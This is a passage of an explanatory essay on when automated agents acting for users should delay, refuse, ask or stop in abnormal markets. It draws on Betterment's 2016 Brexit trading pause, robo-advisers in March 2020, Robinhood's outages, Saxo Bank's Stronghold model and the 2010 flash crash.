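# When an automated agent acting for users should stop in abnormal conditions

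## What it means for an agent to stop

On 24 June 2016, hours after Britain voted to leave the European Union, prices were swinging when the New York market opened at 9:30. The American investment service Betterment held its clients' orders, including orders to sell, until about 11:45, American Banker reported.

Betterment is a robo-adviser, an automated service that chooses, buys and maintains an investment portfolio for a client. The *Investor Bulletin* from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, explains that the software usually bases the portfolio on the client's answers to an online questionnaire about goals, income and tolerance for risk. Robo-advisers are an early kind of agent, which is software that acts for a user without asking for approval of each action. Newer agents built on language models write and run code, send messages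 and handle files, and they may shop and pay next. *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank of England (Breeden, 2026), says that consumers have so far mostly used AI agents for recommendations and completed the purchase themselves, while technology firms and payment systems work to automate that last step.

Developers build automated agents for ordinary conditions. When conditions become abnormal, someone has to decide whether the agent should continue, and most experience with that decision comes from finance.

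### How an automated adviser trades

Many robo-advisers buy exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which own a basket of shares or bonds and whose own shares trade on an exchange all day. Rebalancing means trading to bring the portfolio back to its intended mix. If a client wants 60% shares and 40% bonds, and a good year for shares turns that into 64% and 36%, the software sells some of the share fund and buys bonds. Betterment (2026) says in the client brochure it files with the SEC that it usually tolerates 3% drift in portfolios of stock and bond funds and 7% in its cryptocurrency portfolio. Some robo-advisers also offer tax-loss harvesting, which means selling an investment that has lost value so that the client can use the loss to reduce a tax bill. A client who paid $1,000 for a fund and sells it for $800 has a $200 loss to set against gains on other investments.

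Each of these trades needs someone on the other side. Often that is a market maker, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell and earns the difference between its two prices. It might offer $99.98 for a share in a fund and ask $100.02. If nobody offers a better price, the four-cent difference is the bid-ask spread, and an investor who buys and immediately sells loses four cents a share. Liquidity is how much one can trade quickly without moving the price. A sale of 10,000 shares in a liquid fund might go through within a cent or two of $100, while in an illiquid fund the last few thousand might sell for $97. Liquidity can shrink just when people want it. The *Invest Disclosures* of Ally, an online broker, warn customers that in volatile periods market makers may reduce the order sizes they guarantee or execute orders by hand, which can cause delays and losses.

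A bare 3% rule doesn't account for the spread or liquidity. In 2017 the SEC's staff suggested that robo-advisers disclose the risk that an algorithm might rebalance accounts without regard to market conditions. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2017) commented that robo-advisers routinely do this. It hardly matters on a calm day, when the spread is four cents, but when the spread is two dollars, crossing it costs fifty times as much.

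### Authority given in advance

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of how delegation to agents goes wrong, defines delegation as transferring the authority to carry out tasks to a system. Betterment's clients give the firm authority to decide which securities to buy and sell and when to place the orders. Betterment advises anyone who wants to control the time of day of a trade not to use the service. In November 2025 it managed about $65.1 billion with this kind of discretion.

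A client grants this authority once, and it then stands, but it rests on assumptions. Some are written down; Betterment, for example, discloses that its advice relies partly on historical returns and past price volatility. Others usually are not, such as that there will be buyers, that the prices on the screen are real, and that the client's goals have not changed. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a taxonomy of failures between people and agents, describes how, when conditions change, the grant can remain available without anyone renewing it, narrowing it or returning it to the user. The old permission then lasts longer, or covers more, than anyone intended.

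Language-model agents widen the gap because they work from vague instructions in ordinary language. *Babysitting AI Agents* notes that such instructions give them more discretion. A 3% rule at least specifies a number, but "Keep my savings sensibly invested" gives no guidance for a day when the market drops 8%.

Permission to trade does not obviously include permission to refuse to trade. CFA Institute's *Controlling Trading Behavior Is a Slippery Slope for Advisers* (2016) reports a poll of readers of the institute's newsletter for investment professionals. Of the 644 who answered, 66% said that advisers should never limit clients' trading without their permission, 19% would allow it in the client's best interest, and 15% would allow it in an extraordinary situation. These were volunteers answering within weeks of Betterment's pause, so the split probably reflects professional opinion that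 month better than what clients want. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), users of a general-purpose agent, all of them students, worried instead about the agent acting without permission. They gave it wide latitude on low-stakes work but demanded confirmation before irreversible or externally visible actions, and they objected to unauthorised action more than to incorrect output. On this evidence, an agent could seem to exceed its authority either by selling unasked or by refusing to sell when told to.

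### From a short delay to a full shut-off

For an agent, stopping can mean (from weakest to strongest) delaying an action, refusing new ones, asking a person, reducing the user's exposure, or shutting off altogether.

A delay postpones an action without cancelling it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), a design for controlling agents while they run, calls this "defer". The control system saves the agent's current state and registers a condition to wait for and a deadline. If the condition comes true in time, the agent resumes from its saved state. If the deadline passes first, the control system reviews the case again and may impose something stronger, often a pause or a referral to a human. For example, a rebalancing trade could wait until two o'clock for the spread to fall below five cents. Without a deadline, a delay can last indefinitely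 even if nobody decided that it should. Some delays follow the calendar and need no trigger, meaning a measured condition that starts the stop. Betterment generally places no orders in roughly the first thirty minutes after the market opens, or for fifteen to thirty minutes on either side of a scheduled Federal Reserve interest-rate announcement.

Refusing new actions goes further, because the agent does not queue the order, and a user who still wants it later has to give it again. An agent that pays bills might let a payment already on its way go through but accept no others. An agent can also refuse only some kinds of action. Betterment, for example, reserves the right to disable automated rebalancing for a client, which stops one class of trade and leaves the rest.

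When an agent asks a person, it gives the decision back. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, presents a model with 156 scenarios, each with an instruction, some context and one proposed action. The model can respond in four ways: act, ask for approval, request a missing fact, or refuse for some other reason such as harm. The benchmark separates requests for approval, such as "May I permanently delete this file?", from requests for facts, such as "Which of the two files do you mean?", because the agent needs permission in the first case and information in the second. In a falling market, whether to go ahead with a sale is the client's decision, but most clients could not tell the agent which of two price feeds is right.

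An agent that stops to ask also needs somebody there to answer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more, in around 9% of turns against 5% for new users. They had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is a reasonable way to supervise software during working hours, but it is less useful at night, when users may not be watching. Claude Code's own stops were mostly about the task. According to Claude's own classification, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation. Agents can therefore stop and ask routinely, but these figures are little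 evidence of whether an agent would do so because the world had changed. Breeden considers it unrealistic to have a human in the loop for every action. Singapore's government takes a narrower approach. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* advises organisations to define significant checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval.

Reducing exposure means cutting how much the user could lose, for instance by cancelling open orders or selling part of a holding. This is an unusual kind of stop because the agent has to act, and in the same conditions that raised the doubt. The action itself can also harm the user. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of interrupting AI agents, includes "the liquidated portfolio" among its six scenarios of failed stops. In that scenario, the agent acts before the person it works for can react.

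The most abrupt way to stop an agent is a kill switch, a control that immediately cuts off its ability to act, whatever it is doing. Some products offer something close to this. According to the AI Agent Index's entry on *Claude Code*, the user can pause or stop the agent at any time. Because a kill switch ignores how far the agent has got in a task, it may leave a client who has sold the shares but not yet bought the bonds. Someone also has to use the switch, and that person may not. One scenario in *The Law of Stop* is a pilot who continues an unstable approach to the runway, although the rules require going around and nothing prevents the pilot from doing so.

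### Pauses, halts and outages

Any of those stops is a pause if the agent or its operator chooses it and means it to be temporary. A halt is a stop in trading that an exchange imposes on everyone, sometimes through a circuit breaker, a rule that stops trading when prices move by a set amount. An outage is an unintended stop caused by a fault or an overload.

In 2016 the press wrote that Betterment had "halted" trading, and the next year the SEC's staff used the same word about robo-advisers. Morgan Lewis objected that robo-advisers do not halt trading in securities but use their discretion over when to place orders. The distinction matters because during a pause the market stays open, and one firm's clients miss prices that another firm's clients get. During a halt nobody can trade the security on the exchange, so an agent cannot choose to continue. Betterment generally leaves orders in halted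 securities until the exchange resumes. Some activity can continue during a halt. Robinhood's *Market volatility, circuit breakers, and trading halts* says that customers can still deposit and withdraw money, and that halts on American stock, options and futures exchanges do not directly affect cryptocurrency trading.

Outages tend to happen on the same days as deliberate pauses, because volatile markets bring a rush of orders. In the 1990s, American regulators reminded brokers in FINRA's *Notice to Members 99-11* to have enough systems capacity for days of high volume or high volatility. To a client looking at a phone, an order the firm is holding looks the same as one stuck in an overloaded server. Contracts can also group the two together, as Betterment's 2016 client agreement did. It said, as quoted by CFA Institute, that access might be limited in "periods of market volatility, peak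 demand, systems upgrades, maintenance or for other reasons". The firm can lift its own pause when it likes, but an outage lasts until engineers repair the system.

### What continues during a stop

When an agent stops, the user keeps whatever they already held. Suppose a client asks to sell $50,000 of a share fund and the adviser holds the order for two hours. If the price falls 3% in that time, the client is $1,500 worse off, and if it rises 3%, the client is $1,500 better off. Betterment states that it never delays trading because of a view about whether markets will rise or fall. That answers a charge of speculation, but the delay still isn't neutral, because it keeps the client invested after they asked to sell.

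Buyers can lose as well. Michael Kitces, a financial planner whose network of advisers used Betterment's platform, gave American Banker the example of a client who wants to buy at a discount during the pause but finds by the afternoon that the price has recovered. An agent that has stopped can also miss deadlines it doesn't control, such as the end of a tax year, the due date of a bill or the expiry of an offer.

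The user may also have no way around the stop. Betterment's clients cannot enter orders for execution at a particular time, and they can sell fractions of a fund share but not move them to another broker. The firm also warns that clients may be unable to speak to a person during periods of exceptional volatility. It says, however, that a delay within the day generally does not affect clients' access to their money, because deposits and withdrawals do not depend on the hour of a trade. That is a fair answer for somebody saving for retirement, but a poor one for somebody who cares about the price at a particular time of day. The SEC accordingly suggests that investors ask beforehand whether a robo-adviser can "freeze sales".

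### Three sources of abnormality

Betterment tells its clients that its algorithms may not perform as intended because of several factors, including incorrect assumptions, market changes, available liquidity and changes to data inputs. These factors come from the outside world, the agent itself and the data it receives.

In the first case, the prices are real and the software works as designed, but conditions are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the data used to build or test it. The SEC cautions that some robo-advisers may never have been tested in stressed markets. Waiting can help because the disturbance may pass, and the agent's own measurements remain a reasonable guide to when it has.

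Waiting does not fix a fault in the agent. In 2023, Betterment settled with the SEC, without admitting or denying findings that two coding errors had kept tax-loss harvesting from working for a limited number of customers before 2019. Such errors can occur without market turmoil, and missed trades are hard to notice. Faults can also build up slowly. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* describes agents whose behaviour drifts from their intended role over repeated use, and *The Law of Stop* gives a scenario in which no single step would justify a stop and the drift is visible only when the steps are taken together. A faulty agent is bad at detecting its own faults, so the decision to stop it, and certainly the decision to restart it, should be made outside the agent.

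Bad data can mislead software that is working correctly, even in a calm market. Robinhood explains that its app displays options (contracts to buy or sell a security at a fixed price) at $0.01 during a trading halt, because no orders are going through and the displayed price falls back to that default. A person may guess that the price is wrong, but a program that harvests tax losses could calculate that an option bought for $5 had lost 99.8% of its value and try to sell it. The program should stop acting on that feed and compare it with another, while continuing work that doesn't depend on it. But it first has to detect that the feed may be wrong, which is difficult because it would receive the same $0.01 price if the option really had become almost worthless.

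## Robo-advisers after the Brexit vote and in March 2020

In June 2016 Betterment managed nearly $5 billion. Ordinary savers used it directly, while independent financial advisers used its Betterment Institutional platform to run their clients' accounts. The pause on 24 June delayed orders from both groups, and many of the loudest complaints came from the advisers.

### The morning of 24 June 2016

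Betterment's staff started watching the markets the night before, when news outlets began to report that the Leave campaign might win. Joe Ziemer, the firm's spokesman, told American Banker that there were clear signs of trouble even then, 12 hours before New York opened. Prices had moved sharply in index futures, which let investors trade overnight on the future level of American shares. European exchanges were also in turmoil when they opened at 3 a.m. New York time. By morning the team expected the New York opening to be too rough for long-term investors, although none of Betterment's trades had yet gone wrong.

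Betterment usually waits half an hour after the market opens at 9:30 before sending its first orders because, as Ziemer told the trade news site ThinkAdvisor, volatility at the open "has no value to long-term investors". That Friday, the staff extended the wait past 10:00 and watched four things.

Betterment checked bid-ask spreads in the ETFs its portfolios hold and waited for prices to stop jumping from one moment to the next. It also looked for market makers to return in normal numbers, since fewer of them means fewer competing prices. It watched the order books, which list the offers to buy and sell waiting at each price, because a seller has little idea what a large order will fetch when the book keeps emptying. At around 11:45 it concluded that conditions had "generally normalized", began trading and processed all the orders that had built up.

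According to other reports, trading resumed at noon. Shidler (2016), in *Betterment shut down trading post-Brexit to dodge 'trading blindly into extraordinary volatility'*, counted a 150-minute pause from the market's opening. Betterment normally started trading at 10:00, so the extra delay was between 105 and 120 minutes.

Software could track all four conditions, but according to Ziemer, people weighed them and decided. This surprised some observers. Matthew Fronczke, a consultant quoted in InvestmentNews's *Betterment's move to halt trading following Brexit vote sparks controversy* (2016), concluded that the service was "not truly automated". FutureAdvisor, a competing robo-adviser owned by the asset manager BlackRock, kept trading that day, but it also had human traders check its algorithm's recommendations, as it always did.

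### Who heard about the pause

Advisers received a short email that morning. Michael Kitces's network of advisers wrote back to ask, among other things, when the suspension would end, and Tom Kimberly, the head of Betterment Institutional, sent a second note with some context. American Banker reported that retail clients received nothing. Ziemer explained that these clients rely on Betterment to make day-to-day investment decisions for them.

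An early report in ThinkAdvisor seems to contradict this. It said that Betterment had emailed "clients" about the suspension and promised to notify them when trading resumed. But the phrase it quoted from the email, "initial period of increased volatility", also appears in a statement that Shidler attributed to Kimberly, whose job was to deal with advisers. The email was almost certainly the one to advisers, who were also Betterment's clients in a sense.

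Reuters' *Robo-adviser Betterment suspended trading during Brexit upheaval* cited a Wall Street Journal report that clients had not known about the stop. Jon Stein, Betterment's chief executive, said on CNBC that the only thing he would change was to put a notification in the app, according to Shidler (2016), *Betterment explains why its Brexit-sparked trading halt on Friday wasn't 'suspended' trading*. He also told the Journal that the firm was considering notices in the app or by email at the moment of a trade, as quoted in Finance Magnates' *What Betterment’s Trading Halt After Brexit Teaches About Robo-Advisors*.

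According to ThinkAdvisor's *Betterment Played Favorites With Clients* (2016), the Massachusetts securities division wrote to Betterment on 14 September to object to the difference in notice. It asked the company to change its practices so that all clients were treated equally, and to send a copy of the new practices by 30 September. As a fiduciary, Betterment had a legal duty to put its clients' interests first, and the examiner argued that this included treating them consistently.

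Financial Planning's *Regulators scrutinize Betterment after trading delay* quoted two experts who disagreed about the letter. Brian Hamburger, a compliance consultant who had Betterment as a client but did not represent it in this matter, saw no rule violation. He said that advisers are intermediaries and that a firm may give professionals information they can use. Ron Rhoades, a professor at Western Kentucky University who campaigns for stricter fiduciary standards, thought Betterment had breached its duty. But he doubted that anyone had been harmed, because he thought the outcome would have been the same if the firm had informed everyone.

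Rhoades is mostly right about money held at Betterment, since a notice would not have released the orders. But a notice could still have helped a client with an account elsewhere, who could have sold similar funds there. A client who had requested a sale at 9:45 would also have learned that it had not happened.

### The case for the pause and the case against it

Betterment defended the delay mainly by pointing to the cost of trading. It owned its broker, and brokers have a duty of best execution, which means seeking the most favourable terms reasonably available for a client's order. Ziemer said that Betterment resumed trading once spreads had returned to acceptable levels, and that it gained nothing from waiting. He also complained that people thought of Betterment as a platform for day traders when it was a discretionary adviser, and said that human advisers delay trades all the time.

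Ziemer also cited the flash crash of August 2015, a very fast fall and recovery in prices. He said that Betterment's clients had avoided it entirely because the firm was not trading in the first half hour. That is a good argument for a fixed wait after the opening, but a weaker one for the longer wait in 2016, which rested on judgment. CFA Institute pointed out that Betterment had not suspended trading before, even on days of similar or greater volatility.

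Several competitors kept trading in the same market. Wealthfront, another large robo-adviser, said that trading was orderly and that it saw no reason to stop. Mike Sha, the chief executive of SigFig, said that a firm should stop when trades are not executing properly, but he thought they were executing properly that Friday. His test is close to Betterment's own, so the firms disagreed largely about the facts. The competitors had an obvious interest in looking steadier than Betterment, but unlike Betterment, they had direct experience of trading that morning.

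Vanguard's advisory clients, by contrast, had to telephone an adviser to trade. The adviser would try to calm a worried caller but would place the trade if the caller insisted. Calls that day were 70% above forecast, and the company reported no stoppages or delays. Talking to an adviser slows down a panicky sale but leaves the decision to the client. A robo-adviser with low fees may not have enough staff to take these calls.

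Kitces objected mainly to the length of the halt. He told American Banker that most of the fall had come in the first 30 minutes and the market was flat afterwards, and he questioned why trading had to wait until nearly noon. He had spoken to dozens of upset advisers, who had to tell their own clients that an order could not go through but could not say why or for how long.

Others objected that Betterment had not stated its criterion for a pause. Eric Roberge, a Boston adviser whose clients were unaffected by the pause, wanted to know how Betterment defined extreme volatility and how long a suspension might last. When American Banker asked how much volatility would justify a pause, Betterment did not say. CFA Institute similarly complained that the client agreement did not specify what would start or end a suspension. InvestmentNews noted that the agreement allowed Betterment to suspend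 access with or without notice, so clients had accepted that a pause was possible, though they could not have predicted this one.

The missing criterion would have mattered more if the market had continued to fall. Barry Bernstein, a securities expert quoted by Finance Magnates, asked whether Betterment would then have stayed closed for longer. Its first three conditions suggest that it would not, because a market can fall steadily with narrow spreads and plenty of market makers. The fourth condition, "stable" prices, is less clear. An orderly decline meets it if "stable" means that prices are not jumping about. But if it means that prices have stopped falling, Betterment would have kept clients from selling throughout the decline, when they most wanted to sell.

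Some of the pause's defenders saw it as protection from panic. Lex Sokolin of the technology firm Vanare saw nothing controversial in protecting clients from "well-defined behavioral mistakes", as long as the firm disclosed it. But the hosts of the CNBC programme asked Stein why, on that reasoning, Betterment did not also stop clients from buying into a strong rally at the open. This objection is easier to answer if the pause is justified by trading costs. A wide spread costs both buyers and sellers money, so a pause based on spreads should stop both, whether the market is rising or falling.

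Aaron Klein, who ran the risk-analysis firm Riskalyze, thought the pause was defensible for retail clients, who pay Betterment to exercise judgment for them. He thought it was a lockout for advisers, who exercise their own judgment and had hired Betterment to carry it out. This seems the most useful distinction anyone drew at the time, and it also explains why advisers disagreed so much. J.R. Robinson in Hawaii called it dangerous to keep people from their own money over what he described as a 2% drop. Pam Horack in North Carolina, whose clients were long-term investors, was content to leave the decision to Betterment and glad to get the email.

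### Whether waiting saved clients money

Betterment's claim that the pause protected clients is plausible but unproven. To prove it, Betterment would need figures for the spreads in its ETFs between 10:00 and 11:45, and it gave none in its statements to the press.

Suppose a fund trades at about $100 with a normal spread of four cents. A client who sells 100 shares receives about two cents a share less than the midpoint between the bid and ask prices, which costs $2 on a $10,000 sale. If the spread widens to 50 cents, the cost rises to $25. Waiting for the spread to recover saves $23, but a fall of only 0.23% in the fund's price during the wait would cancel that saving, and a rise of the same size would double it.

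On any single day, market movements will probably matter more to a client than the spread. Betterment could reasonably argue that it can't predict those movements and that they should roughly cancel out over many pauses, while the savings on spreads add up. That argument holds only if spreads stay wide for the whole pause. If they were wide for ten minutes after the open and normal by 10:15, the usual half-hour wait would already have captured most of the benefit.

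The limited evidence on timing tends to support the critics. Kitces remarked that the market was flat after the first half hour. In a comment under Shidler's first article, a reader named Tad Borek wrote that ETF volatility had looked extremely high only very early in the day, within Betterment's normal waiting period. He added that people who sold after noon got less on average than those who sold before noon, while buyers may have gained by chance. Borek gave no figures, and price charts do not show spreads, which can stay wide in a flat market. Neither man therefore refuted Betterment's claim, but they shifted the burden of proof back to the firm.

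Betterment could probably work out today what a trading pause had cost or saved each client. It says a committee regularly reviews its trades, using measures that include the "arrival price", normally the market price when an order comes in. Betterment could compare that price with the one the client eventually received, and separate out the spread.

### Robo-advisers in the coronavirus sell-off

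The last week of February 2020 was the worst for the market in more than a decade, and robo-advisers had never operated in conditions like it. Betterment and Wealthfront both stayed online, according to InvestmentNews' *How robo-advisers performed during coronavirus sell-off* (2020). Both had crashed in February 2018, when the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 4.1%.

A firm that stayed online may not have traded normally, since it can show clients their accounts while holding their orders. The InvestmentNews article also appeared on 4 March, before circuit breakers halted the whole American stock market later that month. No large American robo-adviser is known to have deliberately paused trading in March 2020, but one could have held orders for an hour or two without announcing it, as Betterment did with its retail clients in 2016.

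There was one hint of a quieter kind of waiting. Backend Benchmarking, a research firm that opens accounts at leading robo-advisers to track them, saw very few rebalancing trades after the February falls. Its head of research, David Goldstone, suggested that managers "may be waiting for volatility to die down". If so, they had paused one class of trade, and most clients would never have noticed. (InvestmentNews quoted him as expecting robo-advisers to sell shares and buy bonds, but after a fall in shares rebalancing normally works the other way round.)

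Another possible explanation is that the rules had not yet called for a trade. Suppose software rebalances a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds when the share portion is three percentage points off target, which is roughly Betterment's current tolerance. If bond prices do not change, shares have to fall by about 11.6% before the software trades. A very bad week might not produce a fall that large, but the first quarter of 2020 did. The S&P 500 lost 19.6% over the quarter, according to Backend Benchmarking's *The Robo Report* (2020), and a fall of that size would reduce the share portion to about 54.7%. An outsider who sees no trades therefore cannot tell whether an agent has paused or its rules have not yet required a trade.

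Tax-loss harvesting, which should increase when prices fall, was also inconsistent. Schwab, Wealthfront, Axos Invest and US Bank did a significant amount in the accounts that Backend Benchmarking held, but Goldstone called its absence from many others "unimpressive". The harm from delay is clearer here, because a loss that the software doesn't harvest may disappear when prices recover.

Betterment told InvestmentNews that more of its clients were buying after prices fell than reacting in any other way, and that more money was coming in than going out. Some clients moved towards cash, but not to an extreme degree. A pause intended to prevent panic selling would have blocked many purchases that week. However, these were the firm's own statements about a single week, and it had an incentive to present its clients as calm.

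### Robinhood's outages

Robinhood is a broker whose customers choose their own trades, so it is not a robo-adviser, but its failures show how an unplanned stop affects people who depend on one piece of software. The app crashed when the market opened on Monday 2 March 2020 and was down for the entire trading day (Roberts, 2020, *Robinhood goes down, the stock app missing an entire trading day*). Service returned early on Tuesday and failed again by mid-morning.

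Robinhood blamed the outage on instability in the infrastructure that lets its systems communicate with each other. A surge of orders from nervous investors may have contributed. The outage took down the app, the website and the help centre, so customers could not trade or look for an explanation in the usual places. A separate status page still worked.

Robinhood had another outage a week later, on 9 March, when it reported problems with trading in shares, options and cryptocurrency. It announced at 10:30 that it had found the fault and had partly restored trading by 11:30, according to Morris (2020) in *Robinhood crashes for third time as markets tank*. Morris noted that the first outage had coincided with record gains and that this one came during one of the market's biggest drops. Customers therefore missed a chance to profit and, a week later, a chance to get out.

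FINRA, the body that oversees American brokers, later found that Robinhood did not use its business continuity plan during the outages. The plan covered only events that affected the firm's physical premises, even though the company operates almost entirely through an app. FINRA also found that the firm had failed to supervise its technology reasonably for about three years, and that individual customers had lost tens of thousands of dollars because of the outages.

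Robinhood agreed to pay more than $5 million in restitution for the outages, without admitting or denying the findings. The same settlement included a $57 million fine, FINRA's largest to that date, for the outages as well as misleading information, careless approval of options trading and other failures.

Betterment's two-hour trading suspension in 2016 looks mild compared with Robinhood's outages in March 2020. But nobody could tell Betterment's retail clients or Robinhood's customers in advance when they would be able to trade again.

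### A model that kept trading

Saxo Bank's Stronghold EUR portfolio did not pause trading in March 2020. A model adjusts its holdings to keep the estimated risk within a fixed limit, which the bank calls a risk budget. When markets become more volatile, the same holdings count as riskier, so the model sells some of them and moves into safer ones. Saxo Bank (2020) published an unusually frank account of the results.

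The model had already cut shares to zero in February, and it entered March in its most defensive position since the portfolio began in 2017. Then the bonds it still held started to fall too. On 16 March it sold all its corporate bonds and most of its inflation-linked government bonds. Two days later the estimated risk had moved too far from the target, so the model did an extra rebalancing and sold its covered bonds, which are bank bonds backed by mortgages.

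By then nearly all assets were falling together, which left little that the model could safely hold. Saxo's staff had to add very short-term government bonds to the list of permitted assets so that the model could stay within its limit. They had not seen this happen even when they simulated the 2008 financial crisis, so conditions were out-of-distribution.

The sales were expensive. The average spread on the inflation-linked bond fund peaked at 3.1% during the month, so a seller at that point received about 1.55% less than the midpoint price, or €155 less on a €10,000 sale. At one point the corporate bond fund traded 5.7% below the reported value of its bonds, although Saxo cautioned that their value was very uncertain. The bank knowingly accepted high trading costs rather than exceed its risk limit.

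Then global shares rebounded by 18% while the portfolio held none. It lost 6.5% in March, and its benchmark lost 3.7%. The benchmark was a fixed mix with 35% in global shares, rebalanced once a quarter, so it had low trading costs and took part in the recovery. Saxo's year-to-date returns (down 8.6% for the portfolio and 7.1% for the benchmark) imply that the portfolio had lost about 2.2% by the end of February and the benchmark about 3.5%. The early retreat from shares had helped, but the portfolio lost more than that advantage in March.

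A pause rule like Betterment's, which waits for spreads to recover, would probably have blocked the sales of 16 March. The portfolio would then have kept its corporate bonds, which regained some of their value after central banks stepped in. But nobody knew on 16 March that this would happen. If prices had kept falling, a paused portfolio would have exceeded its promised level of risk and lost more money. A pause in mid-March also would not have restored the shares that the model had sold in February.

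A defensive trade could also make money that month. The automated adviser Titan, which invests in individual shares, bought a fund on 3 March that gains when the S&P 500 falls. By the end of the month the fund had returned 8.02%, while the index had lost 13.79%, according to *The Robo Report*. Together with Stronghold's loss, this gain shows that one month's results are weak evidence about whether an agent should act or wait.

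Stronghold's lack of a quick way to return to riskier assets was perhaps a bigger weakness than the selling itself. Saxo explained that the model would buy these assets again when their expected returns became high enough, but the market rebounded before then. An agent that sells to reduce risk needs a rule for buying again, just as a paused agent needs a rule for resuming.

### Betterment's policy today

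Betterment's help page *When will my order be executed?* now tells clients that the firm may pause trading in rare cases because of market instability, internal risk controls or operational problems. Betterment says it aims to resume promptly and to be open about the timing. It also tells clients, before they submit an order, when it expects to process it.

This is an improvement on 2016, when retail clients had to learn of the pause from the press. But aiming to be open about timing is weaker than promising to notify everyone at once, and the three reasons are broad enough to cover almost any stop, including an outage. According to Morgan Lewis, the SEC's staff suggested in 2017 that robo-advisers disclose the particular circumstances in which they might halt trading in stressed markets. "Market instability" is a circumstance, but it is too vague for a client to tell whether a given morning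 would qualify. The help page does not mention the spreads, market makers and order books that Ziemer listed in 2016.

Klein's distinction between buying judgment and buying execution also applies to a newer Betterment service. Since late 2025, the firm has let clients choose their own shares and ETFs in a separate part of their account. It makes no investment decisions there, but keeps some discretion over the time and price of each trade. A client who has decided to sell a particular share has more reason to resent a delay than one who has left everything to the firm. The sums were still small in November 2025, at about $20 million.

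Betterment pays for trades out of a bundled fee, so it gains by trading less, and it has disclosed this as a conflict of interest. Since September 2025 its affiliated broker has also received a share of certain payments on orders, which gives it a reason to trade more. Neither incentive does much to favour a short pause, because the delayed orders still go to the market afterwards and Betterment does not offset clients' purchases against other clients' sales.

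For everyday protection, Betterment uses a milder measure, the marketable limit order. A limit order sets the highest price at which a client will buy or the lowest at which they will sell. It is marketable if the limit allows the trade to go through immediately at the current price. Suppose a fund is on offer at $100.02 and Betterment sends an order to buy at up to $100.10. Normally the client gets the shares at $100.02. If the price jumps to $103 before the order arrives, the order does not go through, whereas an order without a limit could have bought at $103.

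In effect this pauses a single trade while its price is bad. Other trades continue, and nobody has to decide that the whole market is abnormal. It would also have avoided much of the argument in 2016, since advisers' orders would have gone through whenever a reasonable price was available.

Betterment sets the limit near the current market price, so it protects clients only from price moves that happen after the firm has checked the price. If the spread is already two dollars wide when the order goes out, a limit close to the asking price lets the client pay nearly all of the extra cost. To avoid such trades, the firm still has to check the spread first and be willing to wait.

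## What investigations of flash crashes found

Flash crashes are better documented than Betterment's 2016 pause because regulators can make exchanges and trading firms hand over data on individual orders. The data show, sometimes to the second, which programs kept trading, which stopped, and what happened to prices.

### The selling program of 6 May 2010

At 2:32 p.m. New York time on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. Bad news from Europe had already pushed the market down, and the company wanted to protect the shares it owned against a further fall. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, investigated together and released their findings that September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* includes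 those findings. They did not name the seller, but press reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed Financial, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

The program aimed to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price or time. If 50,000 contracts traded in one minute, it would try to sell 4,500 in the next. Rules like this are common and usually sensible, because a busy market can normally absorb more selling.

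But high trading volume does not always mean high liquidity. Much of the trading that afternoon came from high-frequency traders, firms whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second and rarely holds anything for long. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27, they traded more than 27,000 contracts, nearly half of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. They were mostly passing the same contracts back and forth. The program counted these trades as volume and sold faster.

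Selling 75,000 contracts at a 9% share of trading volume requires about 833,000 contracts to change hands. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where the E-Mini trades, counted 5.7 million that day and told regulators in a letter that about 1.6 million of them traded between 2 and 3 p.m. At that hour's average pace, the sale would have taken about half an hour, but it took about 20 minutes. The same firm had earlier taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using both manual trading and algorithms that took price and time into account.

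Between 2:41 and 2:45:27 the E-Mini fell by more than 5%. The high-frequency traders had bought some of the first contracts the program sold, but then began to sell too. Tuzun (2011), who studied the CFTC's trading records for a doctoral dissertation, concluded that these firms made the crash worse but did not trigger it. Buy orders in the E-Mini's order book had shrunk to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

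### Five seconds without trading

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at CME called stop logic halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Stop logic halts trading when a chain of stop orders, which become sell orders once the price falls to a set level, would push the price too far at once. After trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

The selling program did not react to any of this. It had sold about 35,000 contracts before the halt and sold the remaining 40,000 or so afterwards, finishing at about 2:51, while the price was rising. So the price could recover without the seller stopping, but buyers had to come back. The five-second halt may have given their software, or the people watching it, enough time to detect that the contracts had become cheap. Buyers may also have come back without a halt after a 5% fall in under five minutes, and one halt is not enough evidence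 to tell.

The worst price moves in individual stocks came later. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to pause when prices moved too far, so that staff could check the data and how much risk the firm was carrying. Each pause was reasonable for the firm that made it, but together the pauses removed most of the buyers. For some of the remaining sell orders, the only bids left were one-cent placeholders, which market makers had posted to meet a rule that they always quote a price and had never expected anyone to use. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, that had gone through at prices at least 60% away from their values a few minutes earlier.

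CME Group also described what happened when only one exchange slowed trading. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had a mechanism that slowed trading in a stock when its price moved too fast. It slowed Procter & Gamble at 2:45:52 and the consultancy Accenture at 2:46:10. Orders went to other exchanges, where there were fewer buyers. Procter & Gamble reached its low of $39.37 on those exchanges 83 seconds after the slowdown began, and Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54. By then the futures were already recovering. CME had an interest in contrasting its own halt with a competitor's, but the times support the contrast.

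### How much blame the program deserves

CME objected to the attention the selling program received. The program's 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while it ran. The firm selling them was hedging a $75 billion portfolio in a market that was falling anyway.

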